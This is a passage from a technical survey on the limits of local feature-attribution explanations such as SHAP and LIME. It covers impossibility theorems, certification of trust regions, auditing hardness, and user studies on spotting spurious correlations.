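Detecting a spike far from the explained input is a demanding test for a local explanation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) instead examines whether attributions reveal how the model behaves close to that input. For instance, a user may want to know from a feature's attribution whether the output rises or falls when that feature increases slightly.

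The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A complete method satisfies the sum rule. With a linear method, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. LIME and plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them.

Two assumptions concern the data and the model:

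- The feature is continuous near x, and the reference data include some values outside the interval around x that the user is asking about. A single training row can be enough.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain any function that behaves in a given way inside the interval and continues outside it in two linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user applies some rule, possibly with an element of chance, that turns the attribution into a verdict of "rising" or "falling". Specificity is the probability of a correct verdict for the rising model on which the rule does worst, and sensitivity is the same for falling models. For every possible rule,

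specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always answering "rising" gives 1 + 0 = 1. No rule based on the attribution guarantees a higher sum.

The proof changes the model outside the interval to show that every attribution value is compatible with every local behaviour. In the house model, area gets +75 because its contribution is 360 at 120 m² and 285 on average. Suppose instead that the contribution is still 360 at 120 m² but falls by 3 per square metre between 110 and 130 m². With suitable slopes outside that range, the average is still 285. Area then still gets +75, although the model now predicts a lower price for a slightly larger house. Other outer slopes can raise the average to 360 while keeping the original rising slope between 110 and 130 m², which gives area an attribution of zero.

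Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient-based test can perfectly distinguish models that are sensitive to a feature from those that are not, provided the changes in the feature are small enough. SHAP fails at this task because it compares x with the reference data, so an attribution mixes the model's behaviour near x with its behaviour far away. The user cannot separate the two, which also makes the attribution hard to use for finding distant failures.

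### When good explanations limit the average error

*A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) proves an apparently opposite result. If simple local explanations fit a model well across wide neighbourhoods, the model's average error on new data cannot be much larger than its error on the training data.

Their measure of fit is called mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, or MNF. Despite the name, it is an infidelity, so lower is better:

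MNF = average over real inputs x, and over points x′ near x, of ( f(x) − g_x′(x) )²

The usual measure of a local explanation's fidelity builds a surrogate at a real input and tests it on artificial points nearby. Mirrored neighborhood fidelity (MNF) instead tests the surrogates of nearby points on the real input. In a plain-language account of the work, *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, Nagarajan and Li (2021) argue that this makes the measure more robust to irregular behaviour of the model away from the data. This is an advantage for describing typical predictions, but some failures are irregular behaviour of this kind.

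With high probability over the choice of m training examples, and leaving out a term for the confidence level, the bound is

test error ≤ 4 · training error + 2 · MNF + 4 · MNF on the training inputs + c · B · ρ · R · ln m

The errors are mean squared errors, c is a constant, and outputs and true values must lie between −B and B. R is the Rademacher complexity of the simple surrogates, which typically shrinks like 1/√m. ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap, from 1 if they are all the same to √m if they are completely separate. At √m, ρ cancels the benefit of more data and the bound becomes useless.

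Narrow neighbourhoods make MNF small but ρ large, and wide ones do the reverse. Li and colleagues tested neural networks on several regression datasets and found neighbourhood widths at which ρ grew only as m^0.2 while MNF stayed low. They warn that for images and other high-dimensional data, practical neighbourhoods may hardly overlap.

The bound is consistent with the negative results because it uses explanations across the whole distribution and a measurement of how well they fit, whereas Günther and colleagues ask what a single explanation implies on its own. It is also consistent with the argument that detecting an error requires information about the truth, because the training error is computed from true values.

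But the bound limits an average, so it allows rare large errors, just as a surrogate's RMSE does. If it guarantees an RMSE of at most 10,000 euros for a house-price model, no more than 1% of houses can have an error above 100,000 euros, which might be useful to a mortgage lender. The model's prediction could still be wrong by 10 million euros for one house in a million. The only limit on a single error is 2B, which was assumed from the start.

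The bound also weakens if B has to be large. With everything else fixed, the last term grows in proportion to B, so a B a thousand times larger makes that term a thousand times larger. At the growth rate that Li and colleagues measured for ρ, the term shrinks roughly like m^(−0.3), so bringing it back to its original size would take about ten billion times as many training examples. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) gives an earlier bound for local linear explanations, which instead assumes that the model's variance is limited in each neighbourhood. That assumption also limits in advance how much a spike can contribute.

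The MNF term for new data is an average over the whole distribution, so in practice one has to estimate it from a sample of unlabelled inputs. The estimate will be too low if the sample misses a rare failure. Someone with labelled test data could estimate the average error directly, without any explanations. Li and colleagues present the bound mainly as a theoretical link between how easy a model is to explain and how well it generalises.

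They prove a similar bound for explainers that fit all their surrogates to one finite dataset. This bound limits how much worse the surrogates fit new data, but again only on average. They state that it gives no information about the explanation at any particular input.

### Are real models this badly behaved?

The impossibility proofs use functions constructed for the purpose. Training does not produce arbitrary functions, so one might object that the results have little to do with real models. Günther and colleagues' positive results partly support this objection, because they show that explanations become informative once the model is known to be simple enough. They also cite work showing that image classifiers with low curvature can be highly accurate. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not rule out that the structure of the data or the learning algorithm could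 help.

They therefore tested ordinary neural networks on five tabular datasets, including credit approval and the age of abalone, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and explained 20 test inputs for each. To find the right answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and queried the network. They then checked whether the attributions could predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

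SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all of these experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were much better than guessing on only some of the tabular tasks. For images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables may be quite simple, which would make gradients more reliable. Their version of LIME sampled around the explained input, which the LIME library does not do by default for tables.

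Attributions can mislead even when the model is a simple function. Bilodeau and colleagues consider functions of one variable of the form a · xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. Under a mild condition on the reference data, between 25% and 50% of the time a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign from the slope there. This rate is an average over models, so it does not depend on a single malicious example. They also show that the impossibility result for SHAP still holds when the steepness of the models is limited.

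*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can fail even for extremely simple functions with only one group of correlated features. By contrast, it describes Bilodeau and colleagues' result as assuming complex functions with many linear pieces. That description seems unfair, because their proof needs only two linear pieces outside the interval. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead.

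The objection is partly right for typical behaviour, because a gradient or a well-configured LIME explanation of a tabular model can give useful information about small changes to the input. It is much weaker for rare failures. Even in ordinary tree models, Laugel and colleagues found isolated pockets and Ignatiev and colleagues' solver found counterexamples, though many of those were not errors. The experiments on trained networks cannot settle the question, because 200 explanations per dataset would almost certainly miss a failure that affects one input in 10,000. A user who assumes that the model has no spikes is excluding them by assumption rather than learning from an explanation that they are absent.

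## What it takes to certify an explanation across a region

A local explanation usually does not state the region where it holds. Someone who can query the model could estimate this region by testing the surrogate at many inputs around x and reporting a region where it always stayed close to the model. If that region were reliable, an expert could use the maximum infidelity within it, together with a judgement of the surrogate, to rule out large prediction errors.

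Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, state this as an optimisation problem. For a surrogate g fitted at x, find the largest w such that

1 − | f(z) − g(z) | ≥ θ for every z in the box from x − w to x + w

The left-hand side is the fidelity at z, for a model whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. With θ = 0.75, the surrogate's output may differ from the model's by at most 0.25 anywhere in the box.

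The box contains infinitely many inputs, so no finite number of queries can settle the question for an arbitrary model. Their method, Ecertify, aims for a box that is probably correct. It tests one box after another, ten in the experiments, trying a wider box after a pass and a narrower one after a violation. It only queries inputs outside the largest box that has already passed. Each test has a budget of Q queries, and there are three strategies for spending it:

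- **unif** draws all Q inputs evenly from the region.
- **unifI** draws a few centres evenly and then samples around each one from a bell curve. It repeats this with twice as many centres and half as many queries per centre, up to about log₂ Q times.
- **adaptI** also samples around centres, but repeatedly drops the half with the better fidelity and spends more queries around the others.

Unlike LIME, all three return the input with the lowest fidelity if it violates the threshold.

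For unif, the probability of missing the problem is at most

exp( −Q · F )

where F is the share of the tested region in which fidelity is within a margin ε of its lowest value. This is the miss probability from the earlier discussion of sampling, with F in place of p. If the box violates the threshold by at least ε, Ecertify wrongly certifies it with at most this probability.

Suppose the explanation for the house-price model with the million-euro spike at 150 to 151 m² and 40 to 41 years is its gradient at the house of 120 m² and 10 years. A box around that house with a half-width of 40 covers 80 × 80 = 6,400 unit squares, and the spike fills one of them. With F = 1/6,400, the bound on the probability of missing the spike is 86% for 1,000 queries and 21% for 10,000. The box also covers ages from −30 to 50, so more than a third of the queries use impossible negative ages.

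The bounds for unifI and adaptI have the same form, but F refers to the bell curve around the best centre and is much larger if a centre happens to lie near the worst input. The adaptive strategy can therefore save many queries when fidelity declines gradually towards a violation. It has no such guidance with the spike, because the surrogate matches the model exactly everywhere else and every centre looks equally good until a query lands inside the spike.

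### Boxes wider than the true one

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested Ecertify on an artificial model for which they could calculate the correct answer. Near the explained point, their model amounts to the sum of its d features, and the surrogate to 0.75 times that sum. The fidelity is then

1 − 0.25 · | z₁ + z₂ + … + z_d |

which falls below 0.75 when the sum exceeds 1 in size. In a box of half-width w, the sum is largest at a corner, where it equals d · w. The largest correct half-width is therefore 1/d. The table gives the average over ten runs for ten features, where the correct value is 0.1.

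| Queries per box | unif | unifI | adaptI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.142 |
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.060 | 0.080 |
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.085 | 0.110 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.117 | 0.100 |

With the largest budget, unifI certified boxes that were 17% too wide on average, about two standard errors above the correct value. The other two averages were correct, but individual runs varied. The standard error for unif was 0.016, so some of its boxes were almost certainly too wide as well.

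These mistakes are hard to avoid because the violations can occupy a tiny part of the region. In a box of half-width 0.117, they lie in two opposite corners that make up about 2 in 100 million of the volume. It would take roughly 130 million uniform random draws to have a 95% chance of hitting either corner. The violation here is mild, with a lowest fidelity of about 0.71, but a corner of the same size in another model could contain an enormous gap.

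With more features, the corners become almost impossible to find. For 1,000 features, the correct half-width is 0.001, but even in a box ten times wider, only about 4 in 100 million points violate the threshold. Ecertify's widths still came close to the correct ones, apparently in part because it uses a cautious rule for shrinking the box. After a violation, it limits later boxes to the smallest coordinate of the violating input that exceeds the last certified width. When Dhurandhar and colleagues used the largest or the average coordinate instead, the boxes became too wide in high dimensions.

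Using the bound exp(−QF) requires knowing F, which is unknown for real models. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it by smoothing the sampled fidelities into a continuous distribution. For ten features and 10,000 queries, they report a probability of 1.000 that unif gets within 0.01 of the lowest fidelity. But in a box of the correct width, the inputs with fidelity that close to the minimum fill about 6 parts in 100 trillion of the volume, so 10,000 uniform draws would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching them. An estimate of F from sampled values is therefore least reliable in a corner that no draw has reached, where accuracy matters most.

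The experiments on real data certified LIME and SHAP explanations of image classifiers and of models trained on two tabular datasets. LIME's boxes were typically much wider than SHAP's, although LIME was often less faithful at the explained input itself. For one customer in a home-equity credit dataset with 23 features, LIME's fidelity at the input was already below the required 0.75, so there was no box to certify.

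They also reused certified LIME explanations for other customers in the credit data, which saved about 80% of the queries. But they counted a customer as covered if just the 60% of features that LIME ranked highest fell inside the box. When they required the top 80%, the boxes covered almost no other customers. They attribute this to the small dataset, which has fewer than 7,000 training rows.

### A worst case that has to be finite

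Dhurandhar and colleagues offer a second estimate that does not require F. It comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that extrapolates from the largest or smallest values in a sample. If a₁ is the lowest sampled fidelity and a₂ the second lowest, the probability that the true minimum lies within ε of a₁ is approximately

( 1 + (a₂ − a₁)/ε )^(−κ), with κ = d/2

A large difference between a₁ and a₂ suggests that a bigger sample would contain even lower values. These figures are smaller than those from the smoothed distribution. For ten features and 10,000 queries, the probability is 0.317 for unif and 0.645 for a variant of unifI.

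The formula assumes that a finite minimum exists and that the share of inputs within ε of it shrinks like a power of ε. The first assumption holds in their setting because the outputs lie between 0 and 1. It fails for the earlier example in which a feature u lies between 0 and 1 and the infidelity is 1/√u. In 5,000 draws, the two largest gaps are typically around 71 and 50, which correspond to fidelities of −70 and −49. With one feature and ε = 21, the formula gives

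(1 + 21/21)^(−1/2) ≈ 0.71

a 71% probability that the true minimum is at most 21 below the lowest value found. The actual probability is zero, because there is no minimum.

### Why a sample cannot bound an average

Without further assumptions, even the average gap cannot be guaranteed, let alone the maximum. In 1956, the statisticians Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved that if a quantity may follow any distribution with a finite mean, no procedure can compute a useful upper limit on that mean from a finite sample and be right with a fixed probability for every such distribution.

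The reason is a simple trick. Suppose the gap between surrogate and model is always zero in one world. In another world, it is zero except in 2 of every million draws, where it is M. Then

- a sample of 5,000 contains nothing but zeros about 99% of the time in the second world too,
- the average gap in the second world is 0.000002 · M, and M can be as large as one likes.

M has to be 500 billion euros for the average gap to be a million euros. Any procedure that returns a finite limit when every sampled gap is zero is therefore wrong about 99% of the time in some world of this kind. Drawing more inputs does not help, because for any sample size one can make the rare gap rarer and larger.

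A limit on the range of the gaps changes this completely. If every gap lies between 0 and C, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, implies with 95% confidence that

average gap ≤ sample average + C · √( ln 20 / (2n) )

For n = 5,000 and C = 1,000 (a million euros), the last term is about 17 (17,000 euros), and it grows in proportion to C. A limit on the tail also works. If the gaps have a standard deviation of at most 100, the true average is at most about 6 above the sample average, again with 95% confidence. Both kinds of limit have to come from outside the sample.

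A Lipschitz constant is a limit on slope. If the model has the Lipschitz constant ℓ, its output changes by at most ℓ for each unit of distance between two inputs. Dhurandhar and colleagues derive a certificate from this for a linear surrogate that is exact at x. If α is the list of its coefficients and ‖α‖ is the slope in its steepest direction, then

| f(z) − g(z) | ≤ ( ‖α‖ + ℓ ) · distance between x and z

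The surrogate is guaranteed to stay within a tolerance t of the black-box model at every input whose distance from x is at most t / (‖α‖ + ℓ), and establishing this requires no queries. For LIME's surrogate, one would have to add the gap at x to the error bound.

For the house model, the coefficients 3 and −0.5 give ‖α‖ ≈ 3.04. If the developer guarantees that ℓ is at most 10, the gap at the location of the spike, about 43 units away, is at most about 570,000 euros, so a spike of a million euros is impossible. But a tolerance of 10,000 euros gives a certified radius of only 0.77 units, so the certificate would not cover a house one square metre larger, even though the original house model is linear and its gradient is exact everywhere.

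Queries can extend the certificate. If every input in a region is within distance r of a queried one, the largest gap in the region is at most

largest observed gap + ( ‖α‖ + ℓ ) · r

In a square 20 units wide, a grid of 100 queries reduces r to about 1.4, so the second term is about 18,000 euros. With 20 features, a grid with the same ten points per feature requires 10²⁰ queries. The slope limit makes a proof possible from a finite sample, but the sample can be too large to collect.

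The constant ℓ also has to be correct. With black-box access, the steepest slope between two queried inputs gives only a lower bound on ℓ, just as the largest sampled gap gives only a lower bound on the maximum gap. Decision trees generally have no finite ℓ because their outputs jump.

### The cost of the largest faithful box

Ecertify's boxes have the same half-width in every feature. If an explanation holds over a much wider range in some features than in others, a box with sides of different lengths could cover far more inputs. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, study how many evaluations it takes to find the largest such box, where each evaluation checks whether the surrogate is within a given tolerance of the model at one input.

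They consider K models that are hard to tell apart, where K is the number of ways to choose half of the features:

K = C( d, ⌊d/2⌋ )

Each of the K models has a faithful box that is larger by a fixed factor than the best box for a common baseline, but the boxes are in different places. One evaluation can distinguish at most one of the models from the baseline, so after L evaluations at least K − L models remain possible. If the true model is chosen at random, it takes about K/2 evaluations on average to identify it. Until then, the method has to use the smaller box.

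| Features | K | Average evaluations, K/2 | Time for K/2 at 5,000 queries in 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 252 | 126 | under a second |
| 20 | 184,756 | 92,378 | about a minute |
| 30 | 155,117,520 | 77,558,760 | about 13 hours |

Havasi and colleagues call the problem infeasible even for 10 to 30 features. The theorem alone gives little support for that claim at 10 or 20 features, although a practical method may need many more evaluations than the theorem's minimum of K/2. The theorem does show that the problem is infeasible at 50 features, where K/2 is about 63 trillion evaluations, which would take some 1,200 years at the same speed.

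The algorithm therefore looks for a large box rather than the largest one, and accepts a box if, with 99% confidence, at least 99% of its volume is faithful. It finds an interval for each feature separately, then combines groups of features and narrows the intervals whenever it encounters an unfaithful input. Sampling the whole space at once does not work in high dimensions, because the resulting box includes large areas with no sampled points and almost none of its volume is faithful.

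Under these requirements, a single test accepts a box only if 459 random inputs are all faithful, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. The algorithm makes the test stricter with each repetition. On five datasets with 4 to 30 features, it averaged between 13,000 and 245,000 evaluations per explanation. The measured share of faithful volume was usually around 99.99%, much better than required.

Even if an explanation is faithful across 99.99% of a box's volume, the gap between the explanation and the model can have any size in the remaining 0.01%. The percentage refers to volume, not to the share of real cases. In an artificial test with 30 features, the algorithm's boxes had up to about 50 times the volume of the largest perfectly faithful box because they included some unfaithful inputs.

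The boxes can help expose misleading explanations. Havasi and colleagues gave a linear surrogate zero weight for an important feature and compared a model that ignored this feature with one that used it. The box was long along that feature for the model that ignored it and clearly shorter for the model that used it. This method could reveal that a company is hiding its model's use of age, at least to someone who may query the model freely.

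### Audits without free queries

Customers and regulators often have no such access. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor who sees only a random sample of real cases, with the model's output and an explanation for each. A group of rejected job applicants who pool their letters would be in this position. Each explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple classifier that should agree with the model throughout that region.

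The local loss of an explanation is the share of the data in its region on which the simple classifier and the model disagree. The auditor chooses a threshold γ and estimates the share of cases whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ. To judge an explanation, the auditor needs other cases in its region, so the difficulty depends on the locality λ, the smallest share of the data that any region covers.

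For any auditing method, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a model and explanations on which it fails at least a third of the time if the number of cases is at most

c₀ / ( ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

Here ε is the larger of the auditor's two tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. They also describe a method that succeeds with a number of cases of the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/( λ · γ² · ε₁² )

apart from logarithmic factors, where ε₁ is the tolerance for the threshold and ε₂ the tolerance for the estimated share. For small tolerances, both expressions grow almost in proportion to 1/λ. If γ and both tolerances are 0.1 and every region covers at least 1% of the data, the second formula gives about a million cases.

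Regions can be much smaller than 1%. In a theoretical example, the data lie on three concentric spheres of nearly the same radius in d dimensions, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in another. An explanation consists of a ball around the case and a linear classifier. A large ball reaches the middle sphere, which is curved, so no flat boundary separates the classes well. A small ball avoids this but contains hardly any data. For a point on the outer sphere, every such explanation has

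local loss ≥ 1/6 or local mass ≤ 3^(1−d)

where the local mass is the share of the data inside the ball. For d = 20, the second limit is 3^(−19), or about one case in 1.16 billion. An explanation that is wrong on less than a sixth of its region therefore applies to so few cases that an auditor would need more than a billion of them to expect a single one inside. The formula for a successful audit gives about 12 trillion cases.

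The lower bound is much smaller than this count. The proof uses the explicit limit 1/(2592 · λ^(1−8ε)), which for the same λ and ε = 0.01 comes to about 84,000 cases. A large bank has more customers than that. For audits that use between 84,000 and 12 trillion cases, the two theorems do not determine whether the audit can succeed.

The spheres were deliberately chosen as a difficult case, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations of image classifiers are also extremely local in practice. They do not measure how local these explanations are. They think Anchors can give auditable explanations for tabular data with few features, because it looks for rules with large coverage. They exclude SHAP because it is unclear which region and which local classifier a list of Shapley values would correspond to.

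The local loss, like an anchor's precision, measures how often an explanation fails, not how badly. For models that predict numbers, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest instead using the mean squared gap between the explanation's predictions and the model's. This accounts for the size of the errors, but Bahadur and Savage's theorem then applies, so the auditor needs a limit on the gaps from another source.

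A related approach does cover SHAP. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures for classifiers and provide ways to estimate them from samples:

- Consistency is the probability that another case with the same explanation also has the same predicted class.
- Sufficiency is the probability that another case to which the explanation applies has the same predicted class, even if that case received a different explanation.

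Suppose 400 loan applicants receive the explanation "income above 70,000 and debt below 10,000", and the model approves 396 of them. Consistency is 99% for an approved applicant and 1% for a rejected one, and averages about 98% over the group. For Anchors, sufficiency is the same as precision.

SHAP has perfect consistency because its sum rule means that two cases with the same attributions must have the same model output. But with continuous features, two cases rarely have identical attributions, so there is little to compare. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that verification is impossible unless explanations compress the data, which roughly means that many cases have to share an explanation. They also point out that the result depends on where people use the model. An explanation of an animal classifier that ignores marsupials may be acceptable in North America but not in Australia.

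### Hardness when the network is known

So far, the obstacle has been a lack of information about the model. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* shows that even when the auditor has the complete network, finding a good short explanation can be too hard to compute. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) consider linear explanations with at most k non-zero weights that match the model f at x. They measure an explanation's relevance error, the average squared difference between f(z) and f(x) over all altered inputs z that get the same surrogate output as x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

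Deciding whether an explanation with a sufficiently low relevance error exists is NP^PP-hard for neural networks. Computer scientists believe that such problems have no fast general solution, even for a computer that can guess the right features, because it would still have to count over exponentially many inputs. There are 142,506 ways to choose k = 5 of 30 yes-or-no features, and for each choice, about 34 million inputs agree with the input x on the chosen five.

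One step in the proof shows how a network can contain information that no short explanation reveals. It replaces a feature with the parity of k + 1 new features, meaning whether an odd or even number of them is switched on. Knowing only k of them reveals nothing about the parity, because the last one can always reverse it.

Researchers had already found similar results for explanations that only list features. Koriche and colleagues cite proofs that finding the shortest such list is NP-hard even for decision trees, and that finding one close to the shortest is also NP-hard. They also describe a 2026 result by Bassan, Huang and Katz that links the difficulty of computing several types of explanation to mathematical properties of a single function.

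Hardness results concern the worst case, so particular models can be easy. Koriche and colleagues avoid the difficulty by minimising the average squared gap between surrogate and model, their fidelity error, which they can estimate from samples. They draw altered inputs from a distribution that concentrates more closely around x as a parameter σ grows, and prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · fidelity error

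For k = 5, the factor is 32 if σ = 0 and about 1.9 if σ = 2. On small and medium datasets, the exact solver found the best explanation for the sampled inputs within seconds.

This guarantee covers an average, and the number of samples it requires depends on the assumption that the model's outputs lie in a known finite range. The range used here is −1 to 1, but any other fixed range would work. Knowing the range supplies the extra information that Bahadur and Savage showed to be necessary.

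### A certified explanation of a wrong prediction

Even a perfect certificate would concern only the gap between g and f. The credit model 0.3 · income − 0.2 · debt is linear, so its gradient explanation is exact for every applicant. Ecertify would never find a violation, regardless of the box's width or the number of queries, and Havasi and colleagues' algorithm would return a box covering the whole permitted range. The applicant whose income the clerk typed as 8 million lies inside that box but still gets a credit limit 2,376,000 euros too high.

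The size of a certified box also doesn't show how accurate the model is. Ranking models by box size would favor one that wrongly predicts a straight line over one that correctly predicts a strongly curved relationship, because a linear surrogate has an unlimited trust region for the straight-line model but only a small one for the curved model.

To limit prediction errors, someone must also vouch for the surrogate. A loan officer might do so for incomes between 30,000 and 100,000 euros, where the bank has thousands of customers, but is unlikely to do so for an income of 8 million. If the only concern is that the model might output an absurdly large credit limit, verifying a maximum output for the model itself is more direct than certifying its explanation.

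## Whether explanations have helped people find model errors

A local explanation contains no information about the true value, so somebody who knows the subject has to supply it. Since 2016, researchers have tested whether people who see explanations supply it and notice when a model is wrong.

### Wolves in the snow

The best-known success is a demonstration of LIME by Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

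Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three independent readers judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

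| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The effect is large, even for such a small sample. But nearly half of the students had already suspected the snow, probably because they could infer it from the two mistakes. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so part of the improvement may come from the second look.

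LIME could expose this fault because the classifier relied on snow even when it was right, so an explanation of a correctly labelled wolf can reveal the problem before any mistake occurs. By contrast, the million-euro spike in the house-price model has no effect on the output for any house outside it.

In another example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the fault arose naturally from the training data. They trained a text classifier on *20 newsgroups*, a standard collection of old online posts, to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME attributed its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%.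 A second version, trained without many of these words, was less accurate on the held-out posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%).

Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers with no machine learning expertise to choose the better of the two classifiers after reading explanations for six posts side by side. With 100 workers per method, they were good at picking the better classifier, whereas anyone comparing held-out accuracy would have chosen the worse one. In another experiment, workers deleted words they considered irrelevant. Three rounds of less than four minutes each produced classifiers that did much better on the web pages.

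A model can rely on a spurious correlation, which is a pattern that predicts the answer in the data but has no real connection with it. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), this problem is still common because test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. Explanations have an advantage over further testing here, since more test data of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

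The advantage depends on how common the pattern is. Six posts picked at random include at least one with the word "Posting" about 77% of the time. If the word occurred in one post in 10,000, the chance would be 0.06%. Ribeiro and colleagues also tried choosing posts whose explanations together cover the most important words, which worked better than picking at random. But their method adds up a word's importance over all the explanations, so it favours words that matter in many posts.

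### Planted bugs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted several kinds of fault in image classifiers and checked which ones showed up in feature attributions. They tested 15 attribution methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, which produce heatmaps marking the important parts of an image. They compared heatmaps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical heatmaps and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

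One network learned to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird had sky behind it and every dog had a bamboo forest. It could then sort pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The attributions revealed this, with LIME scoring 0.88 and Kernel SHAP 0.78 when compared with a target based on each method's heatmap for the background alone.

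Wrong labels were much harder to detect. Adebayo and colleagues flipped a tenth of the training labels and compared the heatmaps of mislabelled images with those from a network that had learned the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so an engineer looking at these heatmaps would have little reason to suspect the labels.

The test closest to the problem of extreme inputs used pictures unlike the training data. Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on a large collection of general photographs. They compared the attributions with those from a network trained on clothing. The table also gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if both networks rank the pixels' importance in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

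| Network trained on | LIME, similarity | LIME, rank correlation | Kernel SHAP, similarity | Kernel SHAP, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.41 | 0.034 |
| Birds and dogs | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.067 |
| General photographs | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.38 | −0.045 |

The heatmaps look moderately similar, but their pixel rankings have almost nothing in common, so a careful statistical comparison would reveal the problem. However, that comparison requires a network that suits the pictures, and anyone who had one would use it instead.

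Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the models' predictions, and heatmaps from three gradient methods, but no heatmaps from LIME or SHAP. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. The median ratings were 3 or 4 for a sound model, 2 or 3 for one that relied on the background, and 1 or 2 for one trained with wrong labels.

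The testers rejected the model trained on wrong labels mostly because they could see that it named the wrong breed. They judged the same way when a network's weights had been partly erased or when it had to classify unfamiliar breeds. They needed the heatmaps only to detect the background fault. Most testers noticed that the heatmaps highlighted an unexpected part of the picture, but some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on the predictions in a task they know nothing about. But people would also find it harder to recognise a strange explanation in such a task.

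### Faults that the user does not suspect

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) considers an engineer who, unlike the experimenters in the background test, does not know what to look for. She has to approve a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, unaware that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

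They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. In the faulty networks' training data, every image in one class had an artifact (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). A network counted as faulty if adding the artifact made it assign more than 85% of other images to that class, and as sound if no artifact did so for as many as 10%.

The heatmaps usually highlighted the tag in images that contained it, but they did so for sound networks as well as flawed ones. The table shows how similar the heatmaps were to an ideal one that marks only the tag. Guided backpropagation is another gradient-based method.

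| Task and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, network uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, network ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds, network uses the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, network ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored the tag than when it relied on it. An engineer who rejected every model whose explanation highlighted the tag would therefore reject many sound ones. All the methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the experimenters knew about it.

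LIME may have a related problem. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) added a bright pixel to the corner of images, and in several cases the attributions of LIME and three other methods shifted towards that corner. The paper treats this as a weakness of the explainers, but a faithful explanation should highlight the pixel if the model uses it. In the same paper, LIME and SHAP described linear relationships correctly with or without a spurious feature.

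A heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image. The faulty and the sound networks produced rather different heatmaps for images without a tag, with similarities between 0.32 and 0.42 for three of the four methods. But the engineer has only one network, so she cannot make this comparison.

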